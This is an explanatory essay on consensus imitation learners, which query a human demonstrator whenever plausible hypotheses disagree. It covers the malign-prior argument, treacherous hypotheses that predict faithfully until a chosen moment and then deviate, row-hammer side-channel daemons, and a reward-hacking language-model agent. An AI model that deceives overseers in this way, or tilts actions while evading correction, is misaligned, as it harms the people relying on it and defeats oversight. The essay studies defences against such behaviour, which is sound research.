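# Why malign hypotheses in a consensus learner can only waste queries, and when they can do more

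## Learning from a demonstrator when some hypotheses are malign

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to do a job by watching a demonstrator who already does it. The demonstrator is usually a person and sometimes another program. The learner predicts the demonstrator's next action and gradually takes over the work. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes a travel agent who picks restaurants for a few fussy clients. She chooses by intuition and could not write down her rule, so a learner that watches her choose might free up some of her time. But clients will quit if they notice that the recommendations have gone wrong.

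Cohen and colleagues point out that earlier theory covered only environments that restart, as if a driving program got a new car after every crash. In an environment that doesn't restart, one bad action can spoil everything after it, so the learner needs a rule for deciding when its guess about the demonstrator is good enough to act on. A consensus learner's rule is to act only when all its plausible guesses agree, and otherwise to ask the demonstrator.

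Some of a consensus learner's hypotheses might be malign, meaning that they predict the demonstrator well until a chosen moment, then predict something else in order to cause harm. How the learner weighs its hypotheses and turns them into actions determines whether a malign one can do more than waste the demonstrator's time.

### Weights and queries

A hypothesis, in this setting, is one candidate rule for what the demonstrator does, given everything that has happened so far. The learner holds many hypotheses at once. Before it has seen anything it gives each a prior weight, a share of belief, and the shares add up to one. A query is a step at which the demonstrator chooses the action and the learner observes the choice. After each query the learner multiplies every hypothesis's weight by the probability which that hypothesis had given to the action the demonstrator took, and rescales so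 that the total is one again. This is Bayes' rule, and the result is the posterior weight:

posterior weight of h ∝ prior weight of h × p_h(a₁) × p_h(a₂) × … × p_h(aₙ)

Here a₁ to aₙ are the actions the demonstrator chose at the n queries so far, and p_h(a) is the probability that hypothesis h gave to action a at that query. Suppose two hypotheses each have weight 1/2. If one gave the observed action a probability of 0.9 and the other gave it 0.3, their weights become 3/4 and 1/4. If a hypothesis gave the observed action a probability of 0, its weight becomes 0 and stays there.

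The weights do not change when the learner acts alone, because those steps provide no evidence about the demonstrator. When the learner queries, hypotheses that make the same prediction keep the same relative weights. If a malign hypothesis matches the true hypothesis (the one that matches the demonstrator exactly) through a thousand queries, the ratio between their weights is the same as at the start. Only a deviation, a step at which the malign hypothesis predicts something the demonstrator would not do, can change that ratio.

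### From weights to actions

Suppose the demonstrator runs a chemical plant and would keep a certain valve shut at this step. The true hypothesis has posterior weight 0.3. A harmless but inaccurate hypothesis, which happens to be right about the valve, also has 0.3. A malign hypothesis has 0.4 and predicts that the demonstrator will open the valve.

A learner that follows its single best hypothesis opens the valve, because a malign hypothesis ranks highest. A learner that follows the weighted majority keeps the valve shut, by 0.6 to 0.4, but its safety depends on the weights. If half of the harmless hypothesis's weight went to a second malign hypothesis that deviates at the same step, "open" would win by 0.55 to 0.45. A consensus learner queries the demonstrator in both cases. The demonstrator keeps the valve shut, and the malign hypotheses lose their weight because they predicted otherwise.

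Ordinary learning theory limits how many mistakes the other two learners can make, but not how much damage each mistake does. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), the forum post in which Cohen announced the paper, he noted that the error bound for a full Bayesian mixture grows with the logarithm of 1/w, where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis, while the bound for following the single best hypothesis grows with 1/w itself. Suppose all hypotheses make definite predictions and the learner always finds out afterwards what the demonstrator would have done. Each mistake by the weighted majority then eliminates at least half of the surviving weight, so if w is 1/1000, it can make at most nine mistakes. A learner that follows the single best of a thousand equally weighted hypotheses can make 999. Nine mistakes in a lifetime would be an excellent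 record for a spam filter, but at the chemical plant a malign hypothesis needs only one mistake and can cause it where it does the most damage.

### Why anyone expects malign hypotheses

A learner can contain malign hypotheses that no designer meant to include if it has so many hypotheses that nobody has inspected them. Cohen and colleagues give the example of all programs that compute a policy in linear time, with a prior weight that halves for each extra bit of program length. The idealised version of such a simplicity-weighted prior is the Solomonoff prior, which covers all programs, however long they take to run. The blogger nostalgebraist writes in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano first argued in a 2016 blog post that this prior may be malign.

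Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) gives the fullest exposition of the argument. Suppose someone uses the Solomonoff prior to predict what a person will type next. One program that predicts well simulates the person and the surrounding room. Another simulates the whole universe from its beginning and then locates the typing within it. This program takes vastly longer to run but may well be shorter, since a universe's laws and starting conditions can take less space to write down than the contents of a room. A third simulates a different universe with simpler laws, where intelligent beings have evolved and built a simulation of ours. Those beings may care about what happens here. They can work out that their own universe is simple, that programs simulating it therefore carry weight in other people's predictions, and that they control some of what those programs output. So they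 have a reason to output accurate predictions for as long as this increases the programs' weight, and then, at an important decision, to output whatever prediction suits them.

Xu gives rough estimates of the lengths involved, which he presents as guesses. A universe that gives rise to such beings might take between 10 and 1,000 bytes to specify. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follows a few fixed rules, takes well under a hundred. The observations surrounding an important decision contain perhaps a million bytes of information, so any program that accounts for them must be about that long, and specifying the other universe takes up a negligible part of that length.

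An obvious objection is that a program which predicts well and then turns harmful must be longer than one which simply predicts well, and so must weigh less. Xu replies that the program need only specify the physics of a universe, whose inhabitants then come up with the plan to predict well and later deviate. This is a good reply, but it works only for malign hypotheses in which the plan arises this way. Another objection is that simulating other people's universes uses computing power that the inhabitants could devote to things they value directly. Xu answers that some universes will have plenty, and that the same computation can give them influence over many targets. Beings with different values might also push predictions in opposite directions and cancel out. Xu answers that the exponential penalty on length may leave one simple universe dominant for any given decision, so the strength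 of this objection depends on how concentrated the weight is. The argument also requires that understanding such a prior well enough to control it takes less computing power than using it, and nostalgebraist was not convinced that this is so. A commenter on the same post replied that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem differ enormously in efficiency.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) recalls thinking that a prior which weighs evidence properly cannot be open to attack. If the evidence really favours living in a simulation that someone will tamper with, then a predictor ought to believe it, and so should we. Conversations at a conference, above all with Sam Eisenstat, partly changed his mind. Any predictor we could build is a physical part of the universe it predicts. Solomonoff induction doesn't account for this, and doesn't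 favour programs in which the observations arrive at a computer over programs in which they come from inside a star. The true program therefore needs bits to specify one planet and one set of sensors, while a program whose simulated beings care only about decision makers avoids most of those bits. Wyeth found no clear answer to whether specifying the other universe's laws takes more bits than this saves.

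Wyeth still had many doubts. For the attack to work, the other universe must be simple and must evolve intelligent life early, because a late date takes more bits to specify. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about universes they will never interact with, must have computing power to spare, and may have to coordinate with rivals who are trying the same thing. The predictor under attack must also be able to reason about them. Moments simple enough to single out become rarer over time, so a predictor that keeps passing them without incident should slowly conclude that nobody is tampering, though Wyeth conceded that this could take many years. He guessed that the prior probably isn't malign "in practice".

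A commenter under Wyeth's post suggested replacing the idealised learner with one that caps both the length and the running time of programs, since the usual bound on total prediction error still holds. Another replied that the bound doesn't protect against a program with its own goals, which can delay its false prediction indefinitely. The reply is right because, as with the nine mistakes, the bound limits the number of errors but not when they happen. But it doesn't show that such programs carry much weight. A designer can adopt the consensus rule without knowing whether they do. If malign hypotheses are negligible, the rule leads to some extra queries over ordinary disagreements. If they aren't, the consequences depend on how their weight compares with that of the true hypothesis.

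### The claim and its premises

The claim is that a malign hypothesis in a consensus learner can block an action, which forces a query, but cannot cause an action that the demonstrator would not have taken, because the true hypothesis is among those that must agree. This claim rests on four premises.

1. The true hypothesis is in the consensus set, meaning the hypotheses with enough posterior weight for the learner to consult them. This requires realizability, the assumption that the true hypothesis is among those the learner considers, so that w is above zero. Cohen and colleagues assume that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known countable class, which can be as large as a class of programs. Cohen argued in the forum post that this is easier to satisfy in imitation than in modelling the whole world, since the learner can simply be bigger than the demonstrator. Realizability alone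 is not enough, because a true hypothesis with a tiny weight may still fall below the threshold for consultation, α. A lower α admits more hypotheses. The paper's advice is to set it a few orders of magnitude below w, which the designers will have to estimate.

2. Action needs agreement. The learner must have no other route to acting, such as a default move for when the demonstrator is slow to reply.

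3. Asking is safe and available. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher who had used the same rule earlier, spelled this out in the debate under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*: she assumed that replacing a safe prediction with a query never makes things unsafe, and added that the assumption "can and should be questioned". A program driving at speed cannot stop the traffic while it waits for an answer.

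4. Hypotheses affect the world only through their predictions. Kosoy's name for malign hypotheses that keep to this channel is Cartesian daemons; non-Cartesian daemons do their harm through the physical side effects of being computed. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) gives the example of a row-hammer attack, in which a program reads the same memory cells so rapidly that neighbouring cells flip. Agreement among hypotheses is no defence there, because the damage happens before the learner compares any predictions. The best remedy Kosoy knew of was homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data that stay encrypted throughout.

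### Where the claim came from

The rule predates the 2021 announcement. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2017) described an agent that can hand any choice to an advisor. She proved that the agent learns to do nearly as well as possible over long horizons if one of the hypotheses in its prior is true and the advisor is rational enough. She ended by proposing, as future work, to bound the damage an adversary could do by controlling part of the prior.

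*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) addresses traps, which are states from which no later action can recover the lost value. Suppose one button gives reward forever, another ends all reward forever, and the only way to find out which is which is to press one. No algorithm can be sure of choosing well, so the agent needs an advisor who already knows. Kosoy's algorithm draws a hypothesis at random according to the current weights and follows the policy that is best if that hypothesis is true. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis it has not yet discarded for low weight, and it delegates to the advisor if any of them assigns zero probability to the advisor taking that action. The number of delegations grows only with the fourth root of the planning horizon. The proof assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and takes an optimal action with at least some small probability.

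Cohen, Hutter and Nanda developed their version from a reinforcement learner that Cohen and Hutter had designed in 2020 to plan pessimistically. In February 2021 Cohen presented the new version as an answer to the inner alignment problem, the danger that a learning process selects a program with goals of its own. Kosoy commented that this was exactly the method of her delegative work, and that she had already connected it with daemons. Her agent is meant to outperform its advisor, though, so the advisor has to meet a standard. Cohen and colleagues want only a learner that acts as the demonstrator would. They set no standard for the demonstrator, and the learner will be careless if the demonstrator is.

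## A few deterministic hypotheses, one of them true

The claim holds exactly when the learner has a finite number N of hypotheses, all deterministic, and one of them is true. A deterministic hypothesis predicts a single action at each step. Suppose the learner discards a hypothesis only when that hypothesis mispredicts the demonstrator's action. The consensus set then consists of all the hypotheses that fit every action observed so far. A hypothesis in this set can prevent consensus however small its weight, so the threshold α has no effect.

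This is a special case of Cohen and colleagues' rule. Their learner takes each action with the lowest probability that any consulted hypothesis assigns to it, and queries with the remaining probability. A deterministic hypothesis assigns a probability of 1 to one action and 0 to every other. If all the consulted hypotheses assign 1 to the same action, its lowest probability is 1 and the learner takes it. If even one assigns 1 to a different action, every action has a lowest probability of 0, so the learner always queries.

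### The proof

An action is wrong if the demonstrator would not have taken it. The learner takes no wrong actions and makes at most N − 1 queries.

1. No wrong actions. The learner acts alone only when every surviving hypothesis names the same action. The true hypothesis is always among the survivors, because the demonstrator never contradicts it. So the learner's action is the one that the true hypothesis names, which is what the demonstrator would have done.

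2. At most N − 1 queries. The learner queries only when at least two survivors name different actions. The demonstrator takes one action, so at least one of those survivors turns out to be wrong and the learner discards it. The true hypothesis is never discarded. That leaves N − 1 hypotheses to lose, and each query uses up at least one of them.

The argument that no action is wrong assumes that the true hypothesis is in the consensus set and that the learner acts only when the hypotheses in that set agree. As one participant in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* put it, "the true model always has to approve". The limit on queries assumes that the demonstrator is available, since an unanswered query eliminates no hypotheses. Concluding that the learner does no harm also requires that asking is safe, and both steps assume that hypotheses affect the world only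 through their predictions.

### Five hypotheses over nine days

Suppose the learner at the chemical plant has five hypotheses about the operator. Four are malign, and each of these predicts her correctly on every day except one. H2 and H3 are wrong on the same day, when both predict that she will open the valve but she would keep it shut. The table gives each hypothesis's weight at the start and after each query.

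| Hypothesis | Deviates | Prior weight | After day 3 | After day 5 | After day 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | never | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 1 |
| H1 | day 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H2 | day 5 | 0.3 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| H3 | day 5 | 0.3 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| H4 | day 9 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0 |

On days 1 and 2 all five hypotheses agree, so the learner acts without querying. On day 3 H1 disagrees with the rest, so the learner queries, sees what the operator does, and discards H1. It acts without querying on day 4. On day 5 three quarters of the remaining weight is on opening the valve, and the true hypothesis has only an eighth, but the learner queries anyway. The operator keeps the valve shut, so the learner discards H2 and H3. On day 9 H4 deviates, which causes a third query and leaves only the true hypothesis. The learner never needs to query after that. It has made three queries, one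 fewer than the limit of four, because a single query eliminated both H2 and H3.

A learner that follows the weighted majority acts on all nine days. On day 3 it chooses correctly, by 0.8 to 0.2, but nobody tells it what the operator would have done, so H1 keeps its weight. On day 5 it wrongly opens the valve, by 0.6 to 0.4. Telling it every evening what the operator would have done that day would not have prevented this mistake. The learner would have discarded H1 by day 5, and although H1 is malign, it happens to be right about the valve. Without it, the vote to open the valve would have been 0.6 to 0.2.

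### Why intelligence does not help

Suppose that H2 is a program whose simulated inhabitants understand the plant better than its engineers do, and know that an open valve would do the most damage on day 5. On that day they can still only output a prediction. If they predict that the operator will keep the valve shut, they do nothing to open it. If they predict that she will open it, they disagree with the true hypothesis, so the learner asks her and then discards H2. Their knowledge of the plant only lets them choose the day of that query.

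When the learner asks, the operator keeps the valve shut, as she would have if she were running the plant alone. So blocking an action changes who carries out the step but not what happens. As long as the operator behaves the same way regardless of who took the earlier steps, the plant's history is the same as if she had run it by herself.

Extra weight doesn't help a malign hypothesis either. A participant in the same forum discussion pointed out that a model with n times the posterior weight of the truth still takes one query to stop, not n. Agreement among malign hypotheses doesn't help them either. If all four had named the same wrong action on day 5, with 0.9 of the weight between them, one query would have eliminated them all, whereas the majority learner would have opened the valve by 0.9 to 0.1.

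A malign hypothesis can't beat the consensus learner by waiting for training to end, because the learner has no separate training period. It may go ten years without a query if its hypotheses agree for that long, but it will query on the first day they disagree. Waiting would work against many other designs, such as a learner that asks questions during a training period and then stops.

The proof doesn't assume that false hypotheses are malign. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) retell a parable about an army's neural network that seemed to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy day, and the network had learned to measure brightness. The rule "bright means Soviet" predicts every training label correctly but fails on the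 first Soviet tank photographed under cloud, much as a malign hypothesis would, though nobody planned it. A learner that had kept both this rule and the correct one would have asked about that photograph. Although a malign hypothesis errs where it does the most damage rather than by chance, the consensus rule protects equally well against both kinds of error, because it catches the disagreement wherever it occurs.

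### The same algorithm in learning theory

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) published this proof in *Knows What It Knows* for a different purpose, which was to help programs explore efficiently. One of their examples is a program that repeatedly crosses a small network, looking for the cheapest of three routes. It tries the middle route, which costs 13, and then finds cost estimates that fit everything it has observed. Those estimates put the other two routes at 14 each, so the program keeps taking the middle route and never discovers that the top route costs 12. Its mistake was to treat one set of estimates that fit the data as the only set that did.

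Their remedy is a set of rules known as KWIK, after the paper's title. For each input, the learner must either give an accurate answer or say "I don't know" and then see the correct answer. The run fails if any answer is inaccurate, and there must be a limit on how often the learner says "I don't know". For a finite class of hypotheses and noise-free answers, Li and colleagues give an algorithm they call enumeration. It answers when all surviving hypotheses agree, says "I don't know" when they differ, and removes those that the correct answer contradicts. This is the consensus rule, where the input is the history so far and the answer is the demonstrator's action. The limit on saying "I don't know" is also the same, one less than the number of hypotheses.

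Li and colleagues also let an adversary choose the true hypothesis and every input. This matters because a malign hypothesis may predict correctly until a very unusual situation comes up, and because a learner's own actions may affect which situations come up. Much of learning theory assumes that inputs come from a fixed distribution, and its guarantees allow errors on inputs too rare to have appeared in training. A malign hypothesis could do harm through a wrong prediction on just one such input. The enumeration proof makes no assumption about which inputs are common, so its guarantee also covers rare ones.

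The limit of N − 1 queries is more useful for some classes than for others. Li and colleagues imagine a bar where one regular customer starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict which groups will fight. With ten customers there are 1,024 possible groups, and an owner who only memorized outcomes might have to see them all. But there are only 90 ways to assign the two roles, so enumeration needs at most 89 queries.

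In other cases the number of hypotheses hardly matters. Suppose the task is to give the distance from any place on a map to one unknown point. There are infinitely many candidates for that point, yet three queries are enough. The first answer narrows the candidates to a circle, the second to at most two points, and a third, from a place not in line with the other two, identifies the point. This works because any two candidates disagree almost everywhere, so nearly any query distinguishes them. Malign hypotheses, by contrast, agree with the truth everywhere except at a chosen moment, so no earlier query can distinguish them from it.

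Li and colleagues' definition of KWIK requires the limit on "I don't know"s to hold even when the true hypothesis is not in the class. Enumeration meets this requirement, since the answer to every query still contradicts at least one of the hypotheses that disagreed, but the learner's predictions may then be wrong. If the demonstrator eventually contradicts every hypothesis, the learner at least finds out that something is wrong. If one false hypothesis outlasts the others, the learner follows it and never asks again. So when a learner stops asking questions, its operators can't tell from the number of queries whether it has found the truth or run out of hypotheses that could correct it.

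In 2016, Taylor and her co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment nonprofit, cited the framework as a precedent for guarantees that a system will, after a certain period, make "zero significant mistakes". A talk published as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) presented KWIK as a game that a learner can win with high probability if its class of hypotheses is small and finite, or has a simple linear form. The problems the speaker raised included the restriction to such simple classes and the failure of realizability, meaning that the actual universe won't be among your hypotheses, "since your hypotheses need to fit in your head." The realizability problem is less serious when the learner models only a demonstrator, though a class that contains a faithful model of a person will not be small.

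### Buying fewer queries with mistakes

The majority learner is an older idea. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, describes a halving algorithm for yes-or-no questions, based on an idea he traces to work from 1972. Like enumeration, it keeps every hypothesis that fits the record, but it always answers, and it gives the answer that most of the surviving hypotheses predict. With N hypotheses it makes at most log₂ N mistakes, because each mistake removes at least half of the survivors. For the five hypotheses at the plant, the limit is two mistakes. The learner can make both if every hypothesis has one vote regardless of weight, since the survivors split two against two on day 5 and one against one on day 9, and it may break each tie the wrong way. The limit doesn't restrict when the mistakes happen. As Littlestone points out, an adversary could delay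 them for as long as it liked by repeating one easy question.

Any learner that asks when in doubt can be converted into one that guesses when in doubt, and it will then make no more mistakes than it would have made queries. Converting a guesser into a learner that asks can take far more queries than the guesser made mistakes. *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, gives a class in which each hypothesis labels exactly one of 2ⁿ possible inputs "yes" and all the others "no". A guesser answers "no" until its first mistake, which identifies the true hypothesis. A learner that may never be wrong has to ask about each new input until it finds the "yes", which can take 2ⁿ − 1 queries. With n = 20, that is more than a million queries, compared with one mistake for the guesser. The limit of N − 1 queries can therefore be reached, and whether that many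 queries is practical is a separate question from whether the learner is safe.

Sayedi and colleagues then work out the cases between the two extremes. With a million hypotheses, a learner that makes no mistakes may need 999,999 queries. Allowing one mistake reduces this to about 1,400, allowing two reduces it to 300, and a learner allowed 19 needs no queries at all. In the method for one mistake, the learner goes with the majority when fewer than about a thousand hypotheses dissent, and otherwise it queries. Every query then eliminates at least a thousand hypotheses. If the majority turns out to be wrong, fewer than a thousand hypotheses remain, and the learner switches to strict consensus. This takes about 2,000 queries at most, and adjusting the cut-off along the way reduces that to 1,400.

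This would be a bad tradeoff at the plant, because the true hypothesis may be one of the few that the learner overrules. If 999,999 malign hypotheses all predict that the operator will open the valve, the learner opens it, and the one permitted mistake is the disaster. The improvement comes entirely from ignoring small minorities, but the proof that no action is wrong requires the learner to query even when only one hypothesis disagrees.

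Enumeration and halving both rule out a hypothesis after a single contradiction. Cohen and colleagues note that this is impossible when the demonstrator's choices are partly random.

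## A demonstrator who acts at random

When the demonstrator's choices vary, a single observation rarely proves a hypothesis false. The travel agent in Cohen and colleagues' example recommends different kinds of restaurants on different nights, because many of her clients want variety. A hypothesis about her can at best assign a probability to each choice, and almost any choice she makes is compatible with almost any set of probabilities.

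Suppose the operator of the chemical plant has two acceptable ways to drain a tank. She drains it slowly with probability 0.7 and quickly with probability 0.3, and the true hypothesis assigns exactly those probabilities. A malign hypothesis assigns 0.1 to slowly and 0.9 to quickly. If the learner queries and she drains the tank slowly, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by seven. If she drains it quickly, it divides them by three. Over many queries, the odds in favour of the truth grow by a factor of about 2.8 per query (the geometric mean). But no single query is decisive, and an unlucky run can leave the truth with less weight than it started with.

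Agreement also needs a new definition. Two hypotheses that assign the same action probabilities of 0.70 and 0.69 don't agree exactly, so a learner that acted only on exact agreement might query forever. Cohen and colleagues solve this by making the probability of a query depend on the size of the disagreement.

### The learner's rule

At each step the learner does four things.

1. It updates the posterior weights by Bayes' rule, as before, using only the actions that the demonstrator chose at queries.

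2. It forms the consensus set. It ranks the hypotheses from heaviest to lightest and writes W₁, W₂, W₃ and so on for their posterior weights. The nth hypothesis belongs to the set if

   Wₙ ≥ α × (W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ)

3. It works out how likely it is to take each action without help. This is the lowest probability p_h(a) that any member h of the consensus set gives to action a:

   m(a) = the minimum of p_h(a) over all h in the consensus set

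4. It queries with whatever probability is left over:

   θ = 1 − (the sum of m(a) over all actions)

If the demonstrator takes action a with probability d(a), the probability that a happens at this step is m(a) + θ × d(a). The first term is the probability that the learner takes a without asking, and the second is the probability that it asks and the demonstrator takes a.

As an example of step 2, take five hypotheses with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, and let α be 0.05. The third hypothesis has about 16% of the combined weight of the first three, so it joins the set. The fourth has about 4% of the combined weight of the first four, so it doesn't, and neither does the fifth. The nth heaviest hypothesis holds at most 1/n of the combined weight of the first n, so the set never has more than 1/α members. Any hypothesis with a posterior weight of at least α is in the set.

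The minimum in step 3 comes from the pessimistic reinforcement learner in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). That learner chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected reward over a set of world models. The imitator applies the same pessimism to the demonstrator's probabilities. It takes an action on its own only with the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to that action.

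### One step at the plant

Suppose the consensus set contains just the true hypothesis and the malign one. The table shows how the learner arrives at its overall probabilities.

| | Drain slowly | Drain quickly |
|---|---|---|
| True hypothesis | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Malign hypothesis | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Learner acts alone (the minimum) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Learner queries (θ = 0.6) and the operator chooses | 0.42 | 0.18 |
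| Overall | 0.52 | 0.48 |

The operator alone would drain the tank quickly 30% of the time, but adding the learner raises the chance of a quick drain to 48%. So a malign hypothesis can now affect which action is taken, as well as whether the learner or the operator takes it.

The malign hypothesis assigns 0.9 to the quick drain, which has no effect because the minimum for that action stays at the true 0.3. Its effect comes from assigning only 0.1 to the slow drain. This moves 0.6 of probability from the slow drain to querying the operator, who drains quickly three times in ten. The quick drain can therefore happen either when the learner acts alone or when it queries her.

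This tilt would disappear if the operator, when asked, supplied only the missing probability. The learner is missing 0.6 on the slow drain and nothing on the quick one, so she would have to drain slowly every time it asked. But nobody could tell her to do that without already knowing the probabilities the learner is trying to learn.

This result is the same whether the malign hypothesis has 90% of the posterior weight or 1%, as long as both hypotheses are in the set. A learner that averaged its hypotheses by weight would drain the tank quickly 84% of the time if the malign one had 90% of the weight.

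### The limit on the tilt

At the plant the probability of a quick drain rose by a factor of 1.6, which is 1 + θ. No action's probability can ever rise by more than that while the true hypothesis is in the consensus set. The minimum over the set can't exceed the true hypothesis's own value, so m(a) ≤ d(a), and therefore

m(a) + θ × d(a) ≤ d(a) + θ × d(a) = (1 + θ) × d(a)

Since θ is at most 1, a single step can at most double the probability of any action. If d(a) is zero, the overall probability is also zero, so the learner still never does anything that the demonstrator would never do, as in the deterministic case. But a malign hypothesis can now do more than waste queries. It can also shift the probabilities of actions the demonstrator might take, within a bound.

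More queries don't always produce more tilt. If the malign hypotheses disagree with the truth so completely that θ is 1, the operator makes every choice and the probabilities are exactly hers. With one malign hypothesis and two actions, the quick drain is most likely when the malign hypothesis gives the slow one a probability of zero. The learner then queries with probability 0.7, and a quick drain happens 51% of the time. That is only slightly more than the 48% when the slow drain is left at 0.1, and the malign hypothesis would be eliminated if the operator chose the slow drain at even one query.

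Cohen described the same move in the debate under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. He wrote that a treacherous model that expects a query whenever it errs might "salvage the situation" by shifting probability from an action it dislikes to one it likes a little better and that the demonstrator would also take. If every action she takes with noticeable probability is harmless in any proportion, shifting probability among them is harmless too. But if she makes a dangerous slip once in a thousand steps, a malign hypothesis can raise that to close to twice in a thousand while it stays in the set.

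The factor of 1 + θ comes entirely from the queries. When the learner acts alone, it never takes an action more often than the demonstrator would. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) applies this property to agents that pursue a reward while a penalty keeps them close to an imitator of some trusted person. If the imitator averages its hypotheses, it has to give some probability to actions the person would never take, because it doesn't know enough to rule them out, and the agent can seek out exactly those actions. In the paper's experiment, a language model played a teacher and received a reward for positive sentiment in a student's replies. It learned to say nothing, since an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. An agent held close to the minimum m(a) is held at least as close to the trusted person,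 because the minimum never exceeds that person's probabilities. Cohen and colleagues write that, among learners that ask for help, the consensus learner is the only one proved to have this property with high probability.

### Large shifts and small ones

A malign hypothesis can depart from the truth by a little or a lot. Suppose it starts with the same weight as the true hypothesis and α is 0.001, so it leaves the consensus set once its share of the weight falls below that. With probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, it typically lasts for seven or eight queries, spread over about a dozen steps, and causes about two extra quick drains in that time.

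Now suppose the malign hypothesis uses 0.69 and 0.31. The learner queries at one step in a hundred, and each query reveals very little because the two hypotheses make nearly the same prediction. The malign hypothesis lasts for about 29,000 queries, or nearly three million steps. The chance of a quick drain at any one step rises only from 0.300 to 0.303, but over the whole period this adds almost 9,000 quick drains to the roughly 880,000 that the operator would have caused by herself. This small shift does more damage than the large one if quick drains wear out a pipe, but it hardly matters if the danger is one quick drain at the wrong moment.

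A shift of size x makes the learner query with probability about x, and each query provides evidence proportional to x², so the evidence per step is proportional to x³. Halving the shift makes the malign hypothesis last eight times as long while halving its effect at each step, so its total effect is four times as large.

In the forum debate, Kosoy sketched a query bound for deterministic hypotheses that grows with the ratio of the malign hypotheses' total weight to the true hypothesis's weight. He thought removing the simplifying assumptions would be mostly a technical matter. Christiano expected the number of queries to grow with the square of that ratio for a human who acts at random, because treachery can then consist of small shifts in probability. Cohen was less sure that the extension would be easy. He pointed out that probabilities can tend to zero and still have an infinite sum,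 which can't happen when every probability is 0 or 1.

### How often the learner asks

Cohen and colleagues' first theorem limits the sum of the cubes of the query probabilities. Write |A| for the number of possible actions, w for the prior weight of the true hypothesis and θ_k for the query probability at step k. Theorem 1 is

E[ θ₁³ + θ₂³ + θ₃³ + … ] ≤ S, where S = |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³

E is the expected value, and the sum runs over the learner's whole lifetime, however long. The query probability must therefore shrink fast enough for the sum of its cubes to be finite.

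The proof starts with an easier problem in which the learner sees the demonstrator's choice at every step. Cohen and colleagues show that a weighted average of the n heaviest hypotheses converges on the truth, with a total squared error of at most 6/w + 3. Each member of the consensus set makes up at least a fraction α of the average of the hypotheses ranked no lower than itself. If the member were badly wrong, either this average or the same average without it would be wrong too, so its squared error can exceed theirs by at most a factor of order 1/α². The set has at most 1/α members, and adding up their errors gives the 1/α³ in S, which limits the total of θ² in the easier problem. The actual learner sees the demonstrator's choice only when it queries, which it does with probability θ, so for this learner the proof limits the total of θ × θ² instead.

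The two malign hypotheses at the plant fit this pattern. θ³ is 0.216 for about a dozen steps with the large shift, and one millionth for nearly three million steps with the small one, so it sums to roughly 3 in both cases. The theorem's limit on this sum for the same case, with two actions, a w of 1/2 and an α of 0.001, is 120 billion. Cohen and colleagues call the cubic dependence on α "unfortunate" and don't know whether a better proof could remove it.

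Theorem 1 doesn't limit the total number of queries. If every θ were 0 or 1, as in the deterministic case, cubing would change nothing and the sum would count the queries. But suppose θ_k = k^(−1/2). The learner then asks with probability 1 at the first step, 0.1 at the hundredth and 0.001 at the millionth. The cubes add up to about 2.6 over infinitely many steps. The query probabilities add up to about 2,000 over the first million steps and about 20,000 over the first hundred million, and their sum grows without limit, so the learner never stops asking.

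Theorem 3 turns the limit on queries into a limit on error. It applies when α is below w and the true hypothesis stays in the consensus set throughout, which by Theorem 2 has a probability of at least 1 − α/w. Call this event E*. Then

E[ Σ_k ( Σ_a |m_k(a) − d_k(a)| )³ given E* ] ≤ S / (1 − α/w)

The inner sum is the total gap at step k between the probabilities with which the learner acts alone and the demonstrator's. While the truth is in the set, every m(a) is at or below d(a), so the gaps can't cancel out, and they add up to exactly θ, the leftover probability with which the learner queries. This holds even though the learner doesn't know what the truth is. At the plant, the gaps were 0.6 and 0, and the learner queried with probability 0.6. Theorem 3 is therefore Theorem 1 with a small correction for assuming E*.

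### From one step to a whole history

Convergence isn't enough for safety, since early errors can change everything that follows. Cohen and colleagues therefore compare whole histories of actions and observations. Applying the one-step bound again and again shows that, while the truth stays in the set,

(probability of a history under the learner) / (its probability under the demonstrator) ≤ (1 + θ₁)(1 + θ₂)…(1 + θ_t)

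This requires that neither the environment nor the demonstrator responds differently depending on who chose the earlier actions.

The product can grow quickly. Suppose the true and malign hypotheses at the plant begin with equal weights, α is 0.001, and six quick drains in a row would burst a pipe. The operator alone would start with such a run about 7 times in 10,000. With the learner, this rises to about 120 times in 10,000, roughly 17 (1.6⁶) times as often, even though no single step raises the probability of a quick drain by more than 60%.

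To control the product over long periods, take its logarithm. Since log(1 + θ) is never more than θ, the logarithm of the product is at most θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_t. Theorem 1 limits the sum of the cubes, so the remaining problem is to get from the cubes to the plain sum. Hölder's inequality does this:

θ₁ + … + θ_t ≤ (θ₁³ + … + θ_t³)^(1/3) × t^(2/3)

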